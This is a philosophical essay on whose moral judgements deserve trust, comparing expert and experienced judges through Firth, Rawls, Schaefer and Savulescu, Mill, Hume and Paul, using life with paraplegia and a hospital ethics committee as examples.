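# Experienced and expert judges in ethics, and whether values converge with experience

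## Judging value by asking the right people

One old way to find out what is good or right is to ask people who are well placed to judge. Some philosophers look for people who reason carefully and keep an open mind, while others look for people who have lived through whatever is in question. This choice matters in medicine, for example when judging how good life is with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs and lower body, often from a spinal cord injury) compared with life before the injury.

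Doctors, ethicists, the general public and people who live with paraplegia may disagree about how good life with paraplegia is. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, able-bodied people often assume that physical disability makes a life worse. Physicians seem to share this assumption. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on end-of-life conflicts, reports that 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of patients who had one were glad to be alive. The article cites these figures secondhand, so they are more reliable for the direction of the gap than for its size.

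But a person can be glad to be alive in a wheelchair and still think that walking was better. *Disability, discrimination and death*, an ethics paper on rationing treatment for newborns, relies on this distinction. Its argument depends on whether life with the full ability to walk is generally better for a person, not on whether life in a wheelchair is worth living. Critics may reply that disabled people's own reports suggest the loss is smaller than outsiders believe. Somebody has to decide whose answer counts for each question.

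### Expert judges and experienced judges

An expert judge is someone whose moral judgement others trust because of her reasoning skill, knowledge and openness. An experienced judge is someone whose judgement of value others trust because he has lived through the things being compared. John Rawls's 1951 tests for a "competent moral judge" describe someone close to the expert, while John Stuart Mill and David Hume both gave weight to first-hand experience.

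A person can easily be an expert judge without being an experienced one, or the reverse. A professor of medical ethics may know the whole literature on spinal injury but have walked all her life. A builder paralysed by a fall from a roof at thirty has lived both with and without paraplegia, but the fall did not teach him to spot a bad argument or to notice when he is generalising from his own case. Paraplegia alone does not make someone an experienced judge of how the two lives compare, because a person who has had it from birth knows only one of them and in that respect is no better placed than the professor.

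The builder does know the details. An outsider imagining paraplegia is likely to think first of the wheelchair. *Gaps in recovery priorities* cites an earlier study in which people with paraplegia put a high priority on recovering sexual function, and in which bowel and bladder function mattered as much as walking. In later surveys, the top priorities were walking in India, pain and spasticity in Korea, and bladder and bowel function in China. Recovery priorities don't measure how good people think their lives are, but these differences suggest that experienced judges may disagree among themselves.

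Living a life plausibly helps a person know how well it goes for them. But whether a hospital may use that judgment to ration treatment is a question about fairness, where the builder's experience gives him much less of an advantage and the professor's skills count for more.

### Four steps from judges to values

The method has the same four steps whichever judges one prefers: select the judges, collect their judgements under good conditions, look for agreement, and infer from the agreement what is valuable. For the paraplegia question, an investigator might pick people who were injured as adults at least five years ago. She would interview them when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from any particular answer. Philosophers call a judgement made under such conditions a considered judgement. If nearly all of them rated life with and without paraplegia about equal, she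 would conclude that paraplegia reduces the value of a life only a little.

A fault at any step affects the conclusion. The investigator's sample leaves out everyone who died in the first five years, and probably many who were too unhappy to take part. The wording of her questions also matters. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses the body) who use a feeding tube, found that they answered questions about quality of life by naming the good things they still experienced, not by comparing their present life with their earlier one. So if she asks only "how good is your life?", she may get sincere and accurate answers to a question she did not mean to ask. Agreement among the judges can also mislead her, because a shared prejudice would produce it just as knowledge would.

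Even if all of this goes well, it shows only that suitable people judge a life to be good. To conclude that the life is good, we must also assume that their verdicts correspond to its value, which could be true for two quite different reasons.

### The question in Plato's *Euthyphro*

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, the classic discussion of this point, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a man with a reputation for piety, what holiness is. Euthyphro replies that "what is dear to the gods is holy" (Perseus translation). Socrates objects that one god may like what another hates, so they agree to narrow the definition to what all the gods love.

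Socrates then asks whether being holy explains being loved by the gods, or the reverse. A parcel is in the state of being carried because somebody carries it, and likewise a thing is dear to the gods because they love it, not the other way round. Yet Euthyphro also accepts that the gods love holy things because those things are holy. If "holy" simply meant "dear to the gods", the gods would love holy things because they are dear to the gods, which is the explanation Socrates and Euthyphro have just ruled out. The analysis in Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro* sets out this contradiction. Being holy and being loved by all the gods might belong to exactly the same things and still be different properties.

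Asking good judges what is valuable can be understood in two ways, which parallel the two sides of the Euthyphro dilemma about the gods. On the evidential reading, the judges' verdicts are evidence of what is valuable, and it would be valuable whatever they thought of it. On the constitutive reading, something is valuable because suitable judges endorse it. The evidential reading implies a standard independent of the judges, but leaves open what that standard is and how they detect it. The constitutive reading makes it hard to say what reason the judges had for endorsing one thing over another.

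Suppose good judges disagree about how good life with paraplegia is. On the evidential reading, at least one of them is wrong, just as at least one of two thermometers is wrong if they show different temperatures in the same bath. Someone who holds this view should expect to find a source of error, and either side could be mistaken. As *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* explains, patients may misreport their well-being, while healthy people may dwell on what would change and underestimate how much people adapt. If a long search finds no error, confidence in the judges should fall, but the value of the life doesn't change.

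On the constitutive reading, when fully suitable judges disagree, there is no further fact that either side could have missed. If value requires the approval of every suitable judge, as in Euthyphro's stricter definition, then neither answer is correct. If the approval of some judges is enough, the life may be as good as before relative to one group and worse relative to another. A defender can also say that one of the judges was unsuitable, but he must then explain which condition she failed, and he cannot cite her verdict as the failure.

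The two readings are harder to tell apart with real people. No actual doctor or patient meets every condition that a constitutive theorist would impose, so such a theorist will also attribute a first disagreement to ignorance or bias and look for it. The two readings' predictions differ only when there is no ignorance or bias left to correct.

### Realism and anti-realism

These readings connect to a larger dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines them, think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Many add that the facts must be objective. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* adopts that stronger definition, and so distinguishes three kinds of anti-realist. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not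 aim at truth; for A. J. Ayer, to call stealing wrong was to express disapproval of it. Error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on us, as a diamond's price does but its being made of carbon does not.

The evidential reading fits naturally with realism in the strong sense, and the constitutive reading is a form of non-objectivism. Both allow for moral knowledge. Even if value depends on people's judgments, people can know it, just as they can know what a diamond costs. For a noncognitivist or an error theorist, there is no moral fact for the final step of the method to reach, however well the judges agree.

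Disagreement by itself does not refute realism, because people also disagree in fields where nobody doubts that there are facts. Some theorists nonetheless give special weight to disputes among philosophers, who have thought about the issues systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* mentions the dispute between utilitarians and Kantians over what makes an action right. People also seem unwilling to defer to experts when they form moral views, and the encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism counts this as a point against realism. I think this point is weak if people hold back because they cannot tell who the experts are.

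### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth described the limiting case of a perfect judge in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". On his analysis, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. He gave the observer these features:

- It is omniscient about nonmoral facts. It knows every medical, psychological and economic fact about spinal injury.
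- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine all of those facts vividly and at once, including how each life feels from the inside.
- It is disinterested: it has no particular interests of its own at stake.
- It is dispassionate, by which Firth meant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) reports, that it cannot experience any emotions at all.
- It is consistent, so that it reacts in the same way to the same case.
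- In other respects it is a normal human being.

The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular. Taliaferro (2005) points out in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that it would be uninformative to say that an act is right if a being who already knows all the moral facts would approve of it. The traits of ideal observers also have a practical purpose, which Kawall (2013) describes as remedying common flaws in human judgement, such as false beliefs, bias in one's own favour and inconsistency. On the paraplegia question, the omniscience in Firth's list gives the observer all that the professor knows, and omnipercipience gives it what the builder knows, without the observer having to suffer the fall. The difference between expert and experienced judges therefore disappears for an ideal observer, but it remains among human beings because nobody has every trait on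 the list.

Firth's own theory is constitutive. As Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, the favourable attitude of ideal observers makes acts right, rather than merely identifying acts that were already right. But a realist can also use the idea of an ideal observer, as someone who perfectly detects which acts are already right. One of the merits Richard Brandt found in Firth's theory should appeal to both camps. The theory explains why people seek advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why they discard their own earlier opinions that came from self-interest or ignorance.

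It may be hard to find out what an ideal observer would think. Firth wrote that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, discussing Hume, describes the worry that humans can neither take up this standpoint nor begin to predict its verdicts. Kawall replies that we can predict an observer's reactions without sharing its standpoint, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. He thinks people who gather the relevant facts and correct for their biases will be reliable in a broad range of cases. They may use any method that works, including dialogue with others, which Marilyn Friedman recommends. Her reason applies to judgments about paraplegia, because a person's hidden hostility toward disabled people may be obvious to everyone else.

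Kawall's answer is persuasive for his own example, torture, where informed people already agree. It helps less with paraplegia, because the professor and the builder may both be well informed and sincere but still predict different verdicts. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, is sceptical of some of Kawall's solutions and argues that Firth's observer is too remote from human sensibilities to bind or motivate anyone. He instead builds a more modest judge from Adam Smith's impartial spectator. In his version, people start from the reactions of those around them, correct these for misinformation and self-interest, and then extend their concern beyond their own society to everyone an act affects. The last stage matters because a society that overlooked people with paraplegia could complete the earlier stages and still leave them out.

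It is also unclear whether perfect judges would all agree. Taliaferro reports that Thomas Carson developed a version of the theory on which ideal observers can disagree, though Taliaferro saw no reason to expect them to disagree. On Carson's view, as Ben-Moshe describes it, if ideal observers would share an attitude on only some moral issues, the theory falls between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Taliaferro also records the objection that one can coherently suppose an ideal observer to be mistaken. If this were really possible, it would refute the constitutive reading. Some defenders answer that it may only seem possible, like water without H2O.

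Two objections threaten this method no matter which judges are chosen. The first, drift, is that people's values may change with experience through causes other than learning or good reasons, so judges could come to agree without getting closer to the truth. The second, arbitrariness, is that someone has to choose the standard for a good judge, and without an independent reason for that standard, the choice may settle the answer in advance.

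## Choosing moral judges by tests of reasoning and openness

Ideal observers are hypothetical, so anyone who wants expert judges has to find them among ordinary people. Rawls (1951) explained in detail how to do this in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding whose interests should give way when people's interests conflict. In his view, the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether such a procedure exists, not on whether moral codes vary around the world or whether emotions cause moral judgements.

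Rawls modelled his method on inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports a theory. Logicians look at which inferences careful investigators accept, and try to state the rules behind them. Rawls proposed to do the same with the decisions that sensible people make about conflicts of interest. At the time, positivist philosophers dismissed moral theorising as unscientific. Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila (2013), in *The Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls*, read his method as a reply to them, with the decisions of good judges serving as observations do in science. On this reading, if a judge is badly chosen, everything inferred from her decisions is suspect.

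### Rawls's competent judge

A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumed that ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant ones. She has to know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and about the usual effects of common actions, and she has to know the particular facts of the case in front of her. She must also be reasonable. Rawls gives four tests of this. A reasonable person:

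- uses the standards of inductive logic to decide what to believe;
- looks for reasons for and against each option when she faces a moral question;
- keeps an open mind, so that she will reconsider an opinion when discussion brings up new evidence or reasons;
- tries to know her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings and to allow for them, without concluding that they will decide the matter anyway.

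Finally, the judge needs what Rawls calls sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. The best source is direct experience, so the more of these interests she knows from her own life, the better she does on this test. Since nobody can live every life, she must also be able to appraise an unfamiliar interest by imagining it, without assuming that it matters to others only as much as it would to her. And she must consider every interest in the case as carefully as if it were her own. The builder has direct experience of paraplegia, while the professor has to rely on her imagination.

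Rawls admits that these tests are vague and that some people will be borderline cases. He thinks we can still recognise the people who clearly pass, because they are the ones we would want to decide a dispute in which we had something to lose.

Rawls defines competent judges by characteristics that help people come to know things in general, and he excludes both a judge's verdicts and her principles from the definition. He does this because he wants to be able to argue that a principle is reasonable partly on the ground that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If an investigator recruited only people who would give scarce treatment to the youngest patient, she would learn nothing from their agreement that the young come first, because she had selected them for that view.

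Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, asks what Rawls could say about judges in Periclean Athens, who accepted and even demanded class distinctions that most people now find repugnant. An intelligent, well-informed Athenian who listened to arguments might meet the tests, and Rawls cannot exclude him for his views on class. Alican grants that many of those who disagree with us will fail some test, but he thinks it unreasonable to assume that all will. He also thinks that requiring judges to know nearly every moral philosophy would not help much, because only a sage could qualify.

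Rawls has a better answer, which is to require that judges give other people's interests the same care as their own. A slave owner who did this would probably not have remained a slave owner. This test does more than any other on the list to exclude an Athenian slave owner, but it is also the least neutral, because he could object that giving everyone's interests equal care is itself a moral principle, and one that he rejects.

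### From judgements to principles

Even a competent judge can decide badly when she is frightened or has not heard both sides. Rawls therefore uses only her considered judgements, which have to meet seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
- She does not stand to gain from the decision in any immediate and personal way.
- The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not too difficult. Rawls excludes hypothetical cases because people have had more opportunity to reflect on familiar problems.
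- She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
- She feels certain of her decision.
- The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way. Agreement thus works as a filter before any principle is in view.
- The judgement is intuitive, in the sense that she did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles.

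An intuitive judgement in this sense can follow a long inquiry and can rely on a common-sense rule such as keeping promises. Rawls excludes only verdicts that a judge derives from a theory. If a utilitarian works out every decision from utilitarianism, her decisions are bound to fit the theory, so the fit is no evidence for it.

Rawls calls the next step explication. Suppose a hospital often has one free place on a rehabilitation programme and several patients who want it, and that competent judges have decided twenty such cases. Each decision only ranks the claims of particular patients, given the facts of their case. An investigator then proposes that the place should go to whoever needs it most, and that equally needy patients should draw lots. Both ideas are in Rawls's own list of principles. If any competent person who applied this rule consistently would reach the same twenty decisions,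 the rule explicates them. The judges need not have had the rule in mind, and it does not explain what caused their decisions. It must be reasonably simple, since a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing.

A principle that fits many people's judgements on many kinds of case has some support, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. Rawls adds three further tests. First, competent judges should come to accept the principle after free discussion. Second, it should settle disputed and new cases, such as the long argument over punishment, in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable. Third, they should sometimes keep the principle and give up a judgement that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame a man for character traits he would have had whatever he chose, but when somebody points out that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, they frequently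 keep the rule and withdraw the blame. The case for the principle is stronger still if a mistaken belief or a narrow bias turns out to explain the original judgement.

Rawls did not test this procedure on a panel of judges. As Mäkinen and Kakkuri-Knuuttila point out, his illustrations begin with finished principles, not with decisions collected from judges. In the 1951 paper he states seven principles of justice and shows that some of them support freedom of thought. He argues, for instance, that the Inquisition was unjust because its belief that heretics increased the number of the damned was not supported by evidence acceptable under inductive logic. That is a good argument, but it does not rely on judges' decisions. The paper carefully describes how to assemble a moral panel but gives no evidence that the panel would agree on principles.

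In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave up the panel. He had already allowed a principle to overturn a judgement in some cases, and he now made mutual correction between the two the core of the method. A person compares her considered judgements, which may now be general as well as particular, with principles and arguments, and revises either side until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the remaining conditions on a considered judgement are that the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Rawls also tells each reader to make up her own mind instead of predicting what others will think, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*.

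The method that replaced the 1951 list suits a philosopher working out a theory of justice over many years. But a hospital that has to fill a seat on its ethics committee by next month needs a way to choose between people, and the list is more useful for that.

### Schaefer and Savulescu's revision

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, took up the list because they want to select and improve the people who make moral decisions in public roles, such as jurors, officials and members of ethics committees. They keep the idea of the competent judge but not the method for deriving principles. They look for capacities that generally raise moral reliability, by which they mean how likely someone is to reach the right moral conclusions. They do not claim that these capacities are sufficient for reliability.

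Tests of reasoning and openness, like Rawls's criteria, do not select judges by their conclusions. An institution that picked committee members for giving the right answers would already have to know the answers it wants the committee to find. It would also need a reason to trust whoever marked the answers.

Schaefer and Savulescu list six capacities. Their biggest change is to intelligence, which Rawls had equated with whatever intelligence tests measure. Much of these tests is quantitative, and they see no clear link between doing sums and reasoning about morality. They keep logical competence, which includes noticing when one's views cannot all be true. In their example, a voter believes that every corrupt politician deserves punishment, however mild the corruption, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he does not deserve punishment. She has to give up at least one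 of these views. They add conceptual understanding, because a person can reason correctly from a muddled idea. Someone who thinks killing is wrong needs to be clear about what counts as killing, and about how much weight the idea has when it conflicts with another.

Empirical competence is Rawls's requirement of knowledge, almost unchanged. To judge whether a senator deserves punishment for taking bribes, a person has to work out whether he took them, and so whether the witness is credible and what the briber got in return. The authors concede that this competence depends on what a person believes as well as how she reasons. They accept it because the beliefs are not moral ones, so testing them does not prejudge a moral question. Openness to revision also comes from Rawls, and it matters because a person gains nothing from noticing a contradiction in her views if she decides to live with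 it.

They replace sympathetic knowledge with empathetic understanding. Sympathy usually includes a wish to relieve suffering, which is already a moral commitment, whereas empathy only means appreciating what another person is going through. They also drop Rawls's demand that judges respond to other people's interests as they would to their own. Under that demand, a judge with a high tolerance for pain would underestimate what others suffer. A man who thinks homosexuality is immoral might say that he would deserve discrimination if he were gay, and so overlook the harm discrimination does to gay people.

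Schaefer and Savulescu add bias avoidance because nothing else on the list stops a judge from favouring herself. They define bias as taking into account factors that are irrelevant to the judgement. But people disagree on moral grounds about which factors are relevant. For example, they disagree about whether giving priority to one's fellow citizens is biased or fair. Schaefer and Savulescu think a few uncontroversial assumptions about relevance do no harm. For readers who disagree, they offer a narrower definition, on which a person is biased only if she relies on factors that are irrelevant by her own standards.

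On the narrower definition, a convinced racist who lets race affect his decisions is not biased. The authors reply that such people are relatively rare in modern society, and that most racism today violates the standards of the person who shows it. That reply may be fair for a hospital choosing a committee now, but it would not have helped in a slave society, where many people sincerely thought race was relevant.

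### Garbage in, garbage out

Schaefer and Savulescu's main objection to their own account starts from this weakness. If a person's basic moral beliefs are badly wrong, better reasoning may lead her to worse conclusions. Their example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who must decide whether to return his friend Jim, a runaway slave, to his owner. On one reading of the novel, Huck believes that the reasons favour turning Jim in, and only his feeling for his friend stops him. A more logical Huck, more willing to follow what he took to be the better reasons, might have dismissed his friendship as a bias and betrayed Jim.

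The first reply relies on the other items on the list. Logic alone might mislead Huck, but support for slavery rested partly on false factual claims about racial inferiority, which empirical competence would help him reject. Empathy would make Jim's likely suffering vivid to him, and bias avoidance could remove racist assumptions. Admittedly, openness might lead him to abandon his sympathy, but it might equally lead him to abandon the morality he grew up with.

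This is convincing about the facts but less so about empathy, because a slaveholder might understand exactly how much enslaved people suffer and still think their suffering matters less than his property. Schaefer and Savulescu chose empathy over sympathy to avoid assuming that suffering calls for relief. This keeps their test neutral, but it also lets a person pass while remaining unmoved. Bias avoidance has a similar problem. By Huck's own standards, his loyalty to Jim is the bias, so an examiner who tells him that his real bias is racial has already taken a position on the moral question.

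Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that the objection is serious only for pessimists. If people who discover a contradiction are as likely to correct it in the right direction as in the wrong one, they still get rid of a set of opinions that could not all be true, which both count as a gain in reliability.

The voter with the corrupt politician shows how small that gain is. Suppose exactly one of her three views is false, and she replaces one of the three with its opposite. She will be right about all three if she replaces the false view, but about only one if she replaces a true view. If the odds of replacing the false view are even, she will on average be right about two out of three, as before. She has gained a chance of being right about everything, but she is no more likely to be right about any given question. This is not an improvement by the paper's own definition of reliability, so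 the argument works only if the odds are better than even.

They ask why anyone would systematically choose wrongly, and they regard pessimism as unfounded until someone answers. In Huck's case, the obvious answer is that nearly everyone he has been taught to respect approves of slavery. Only the other capacities could improve his odds, so this argument depends on the earlier one.

Together, the two replies suggest that better procedure should help when moral mistakes come from false beliefs, confusion or a failure to imagine other people's lives. Schaefer and Savulescu think many disputes come from such mistakes, including disagreements about how common and how harmful racism and sexism are, though they admit the proportion is hard to estimate. But when a person starts from mistaken values, passing the tests offers little protection and may make her more consistently wrong.

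Reflective equilibrium faces the same objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme version from Kelly and McGrath, in which someone starts from the considered judgement that random killing is morally required. One defence compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose absurd results do not discredit scientific procedure. This may be a good defence of the method, but it does not help a hospital tell whether the person it is about to appoint holds similarly absurd starting beliefs.

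### Measuring the capacities

Schaefer and Savulescu do not recommend particular tests, because they think it is an empirical question which tests work. Some of the capacities look fairly easy to test. Questions about logical validity have correct answers, so an examiner could mix valid arguments for repugnant conclusions with invalid arguments for attractive ones and ask only whether each conclusion follows. A quiz on a long case file would test memory and command of the facts. To test empathy, an examiner could ask candidates to predict how patients with some condition answered a survey. A doctor who shared the common pessimism about life with a spinal injury would predict those patients' answers poorly.

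To test for bias, an examiner could first ask the candidate which details should make no difference, such as a patient's race or the order in which two cases appear. Weeks later, the candidate would judge pairs of cases that differ only in those details. This test fits the narrower definition of bias because it holds candidates to their own standards. Some of these details would probably still influence many good candidates, as order and framing influenced professional philosophers in one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

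Conceptual understanding is harder to test, because an examiner can easily mistake disagreement for confusion. A candidate who says that a painless death does not harm the person who dies may be confused about harm, or may agree with Epicurus. One precaution would be to have two examiners with opposed moral views mark each answer, and to count only the marks on which they agree.

Psychologists test openness with questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, Jonathan Baron's term for the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly. Respondents say how far they agree with statements about how people should form beliefs, for example that they should take account of evidence against what they already think. These statements need not mention any moral issue, so the questionnaires can respect Rawls's rule. But they only record what people say about open-mindedness.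 Candidates who want to be chosen can see which answers look good, and those who sincerely approve of changing their minds may never do it. A more revealing test would be to ask candidates for a decision that depends on a stated fact, correct the fact, and see whether they change the decision.

The Defining Issues Test comes closer to measuring moral reasoning itself. James Rest developed it in the 1970s from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops through stages. Test-takers read dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife, and then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. The best-known score depends on how much importance they give to considerations from Kohlberg's highest stages, which concern principles of justice and the moral basis of laws. Giving importance to personal interest, or to obeying the law because it is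 the law, does not raise this score.

Two people can therefore reach opposite verdicts about the theft and get the same score, so in that respect the test is procedural. But Rawls excluded a judge's principles as well as her verdicts from the criteria for selecting judges, and this score depends on which considerations people rank highly. A thoughtful conservative who believes that respect for settled law matters more than abstract ideals would score lower because of a moral view. Defenders can answer that the stages describe how sophisticated someone's reasoning is, not which side she takes. Even if they are right, a philosopher could not select judges by this score and then cite their verdicts as independent support for a morality of abstract principles. Circularity is less of a problem for a hospital, but it would still be choosing a moral outlook along with a level of skill.

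The usual statistics, reliability and validity, would not settle which test to use. In psychology, a test is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example if the same people get similar scores a month later. This does not show that high scorers are morally reliable, because a test can measure stubbornness very consistently. A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A correlation between openness scores and changes of mind would be good evidence that a questionnaire measures openness. But to show that high scorers also make better moral decisions, a researcher would need an independent way of identifying better moral decisions. A correlation between the Defining Issues Test and years of education, for instance, would not provide one.

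### Two candidates for one seat

Suppose the professor and the builder both apply for the vacant seat on the hospital's ethics committee. One of the committee's first decisions will be whether patients with spinal injuries should have lower priority for intensive-care beds.

The professor makes no mistakes on the logic test and explains her concepts clearly. She agrees strongly with every statement in favour of open-mindedness. But when the interviewer corrects a survival figure that her recommendation depended on, she immediately finds another argument for the same recommendation. She also expects patients with paraplegia to describe their lives much more gloomily than they do.

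The builder rejects one valid argument because he hates its conclusion, and he knows little about intensive care. When the interviewer corrects the same figure, he thinks for a while and changes his recommendation. He predicts the answers of people with paraplegia well but does worse with dementia, where he assumes patients will adapt as he did.

The professor and the builder probably both meet Rawls's standard of normal intelligence. The professor would probably do better on the Defining Issues Test, since she would recognise the principled considerations at once, while the builder might rank loyalty to his fellow patients above them. The difference in their scores should not count for much, because it partly reflects what each values.

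The intensive-care rule might apply to the builder's next admission, so he has a personal stake in it. The professor has no such stake, but she derives her verdict from a theory of priority-setting that she has defended for twenty years. Under Rawls's conditions, neither verdict would count as a considered judgement. The objection to the professor matters less for a hospital committee than it did for Rawls. He needed intuitive judgements to test principles, while a committee may be glad to have a member who can state and defend her principles. The builder's stake matters both for testing principles and for serving on a committee. Yet if the hospital excluded everyone with such a stake, it would exclude every patient with paraplegia, and with them the direct experience that Rawls also wanted in a judge.

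If the committee already has someone who can check an argument, the builder is the better choice. A briefing can supply the facts he lacks, and a colleague can point out an invalid step. The professor's habit of defending a conclusion after the arguments for it have failed would be harder to correct, and her skill in argument makes the habit harder to notice. When the committee votes on the intensive-care rule, the builder should declare his interest, and the other members can ask him to give evidence instead of voting.

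## What first-hand experience is supposed to add

The builder's evidence about paraplegia is worth having because he has lived both with and without it. The classic argument for trusting such people comes from Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Critics had said that utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and freedom from pain are good as ends, was fit for swine. Mill answered that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, not just greater in amount. To tell which of two kinds is better, he proposed asking people who have tried both.

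### Mill's test

For Mill, a person can judge between two pleasures only if they know both from experience and are equally capable of enjoying both. One pleasure is more desirable if all or almost all of these judges have a "decided preference" for it, apart from any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it. If they choose it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are able to enjoy, Mill counts it as higher in quality, and quantity hardly matters. For example, a woman has this stronger preference for poetry over cards if she would not give up poetry for a lifetime of cards, not merely if she would rather read poetry than play cards this evening.

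When the judges disagree, Mill lets the majority decide and allows no appeal. This fits poorly with "all or almost all", since 51 judges out of 100 are a majority but far from almost all. He argues that people have no other way to settle even questions of quantity, such as which of two pains is sharper. That is a good reason to ask experienced people but a weaker reason to count their votes, because the other 49 may have made no mistake and may simply enjoy cards more.

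Mill applies the test to whole ways of living as well as to single pleasures. He says that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. He thinks a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side, while Socrates knows both. But although Socrates has eaten, drunk and slept, and so knows many of the fool's pleasures, he has never been a fool and doesn't know what it is like to want nothing beyond them. Mill's rule therefore seems to disqualify Socrates from judging between the two lives, though not between the pleasures.

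### People who choose the lower pleasure

Mill admits that some people who know both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. Some of them give in to temptation, just as people ruin their health for pleasures they know are worth less than health. Others start out with noble enthusiasms and become lazy and selfish. Mill thinks they lost the ability to enjoy higher pleasures before they gave themselves up to lower ones. He calls this ability "a very tender plant", which soon dies in most young people if their work and company give it no exercise. On this account, a man who now only drinks can no longer enjoy poetry, so he isn't choosing drink over it and no longer qualifies as a judge.

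This explanation could protect the test from any counter-evidence if a preference for the lower pleasure is the only evidence that someone has lost the capacity for the higher one. Suppose a woman has read Latin poetry all her life and now prefers television. If she seems torn, Mill can say that she is weak, and if she is calm about it, he can say that she has lost the capacity to enjoy poetry.

But an investigator could test the barrister's capacity separately, by giving her an ode and finding out whether it still moves her and whether she notices as much in it as she used to. If she passes, and on a quiet morning still chooses television for the coming year, neither of Mill's explanations fits and he has to count her vote. He doubts that anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure has ever calmly preferred the lower, but he gives no evidence beyond his own impression. His test can be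 refuted only if investigators establish a person's capacity before asking for her preference.

They would also have to check the judges who prefer books. A scholar who has spent forty years in libraries may have lost the ability to enjoy a dance, and then his vote for books should not count either. Mill worries only about losing the capacity for higher pleasures. If "equally capable" means capable today, the condition also disqualifies the builder, who remembers walking but cannot enjoy it now, and nearly everyone else who has lived both lives. It is more sensible to require that a judge could enjoy each life while he had it, but then the test depends on his memory.

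### Hume's practised critics

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, was writing about art, not ways of living. He gives experience a different job from Mill's. The essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* dates to 1757, lists five marks of a true judge:

- good sense, which the judge needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose;
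- delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture;
- practice in a particular art;
- comparison between works of different kinds and qualities;
- freedom from prejudice.

Hume says that practice improves perception. At first, a person's feeling about a work is obscure and confused, and she can say at most that the whole is beautiful or ugly. With practice she notices the merits and faults of each part. She should also return to a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and a showy piece may please at first but soon become tiresome. This is also a reason not to rely on what the builder thought of paraplegia in his first week.

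Comparison gives the judge a standard for rating what they see. Even the crudest painting has some bright colour and likeness, and Hume thinks it would delight someone who had seen nothing better. Only a person who knows the best work can say how good the painting is. In Hume's terms, the builder has both practice and comparison, while someone paraplegic from birth has only practice.

Mill thinks experience mainly qualifies people to vote, while Hume thinks it makes them better at noticing what is there. Hume relies on the joint verdict of a few people who have all five marks of a good judge. He is also more willing than Mill to leave a disagreement unsettled. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can decide between such blameless preferences, whereas Mill would settle the matter by majority vote.

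### What description leaves out

Both philosophers assume that living through something teaches a person what a description cannot. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) offers an account of this, drawing on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only lived in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting durian for the first time is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about most. Paul argues that having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

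This causes a problem for anyone deciding whether to have a child. She would normally imagine each outcome and consider how much she would value it, but on Paul's view she cannot imagine having a child well enough to do this. She also cannot safely rely on her present preferences, since the child may change them. Paul suggests that she can instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

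An experienced judge knows something that others do not, and he may also have new standards. The new knowledge is a reason to trust him, but the new standards may not be an improvement, since people can adapt to things that are bad for them. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer the other, so waiting for her to gain experience would not settle which is better for her.

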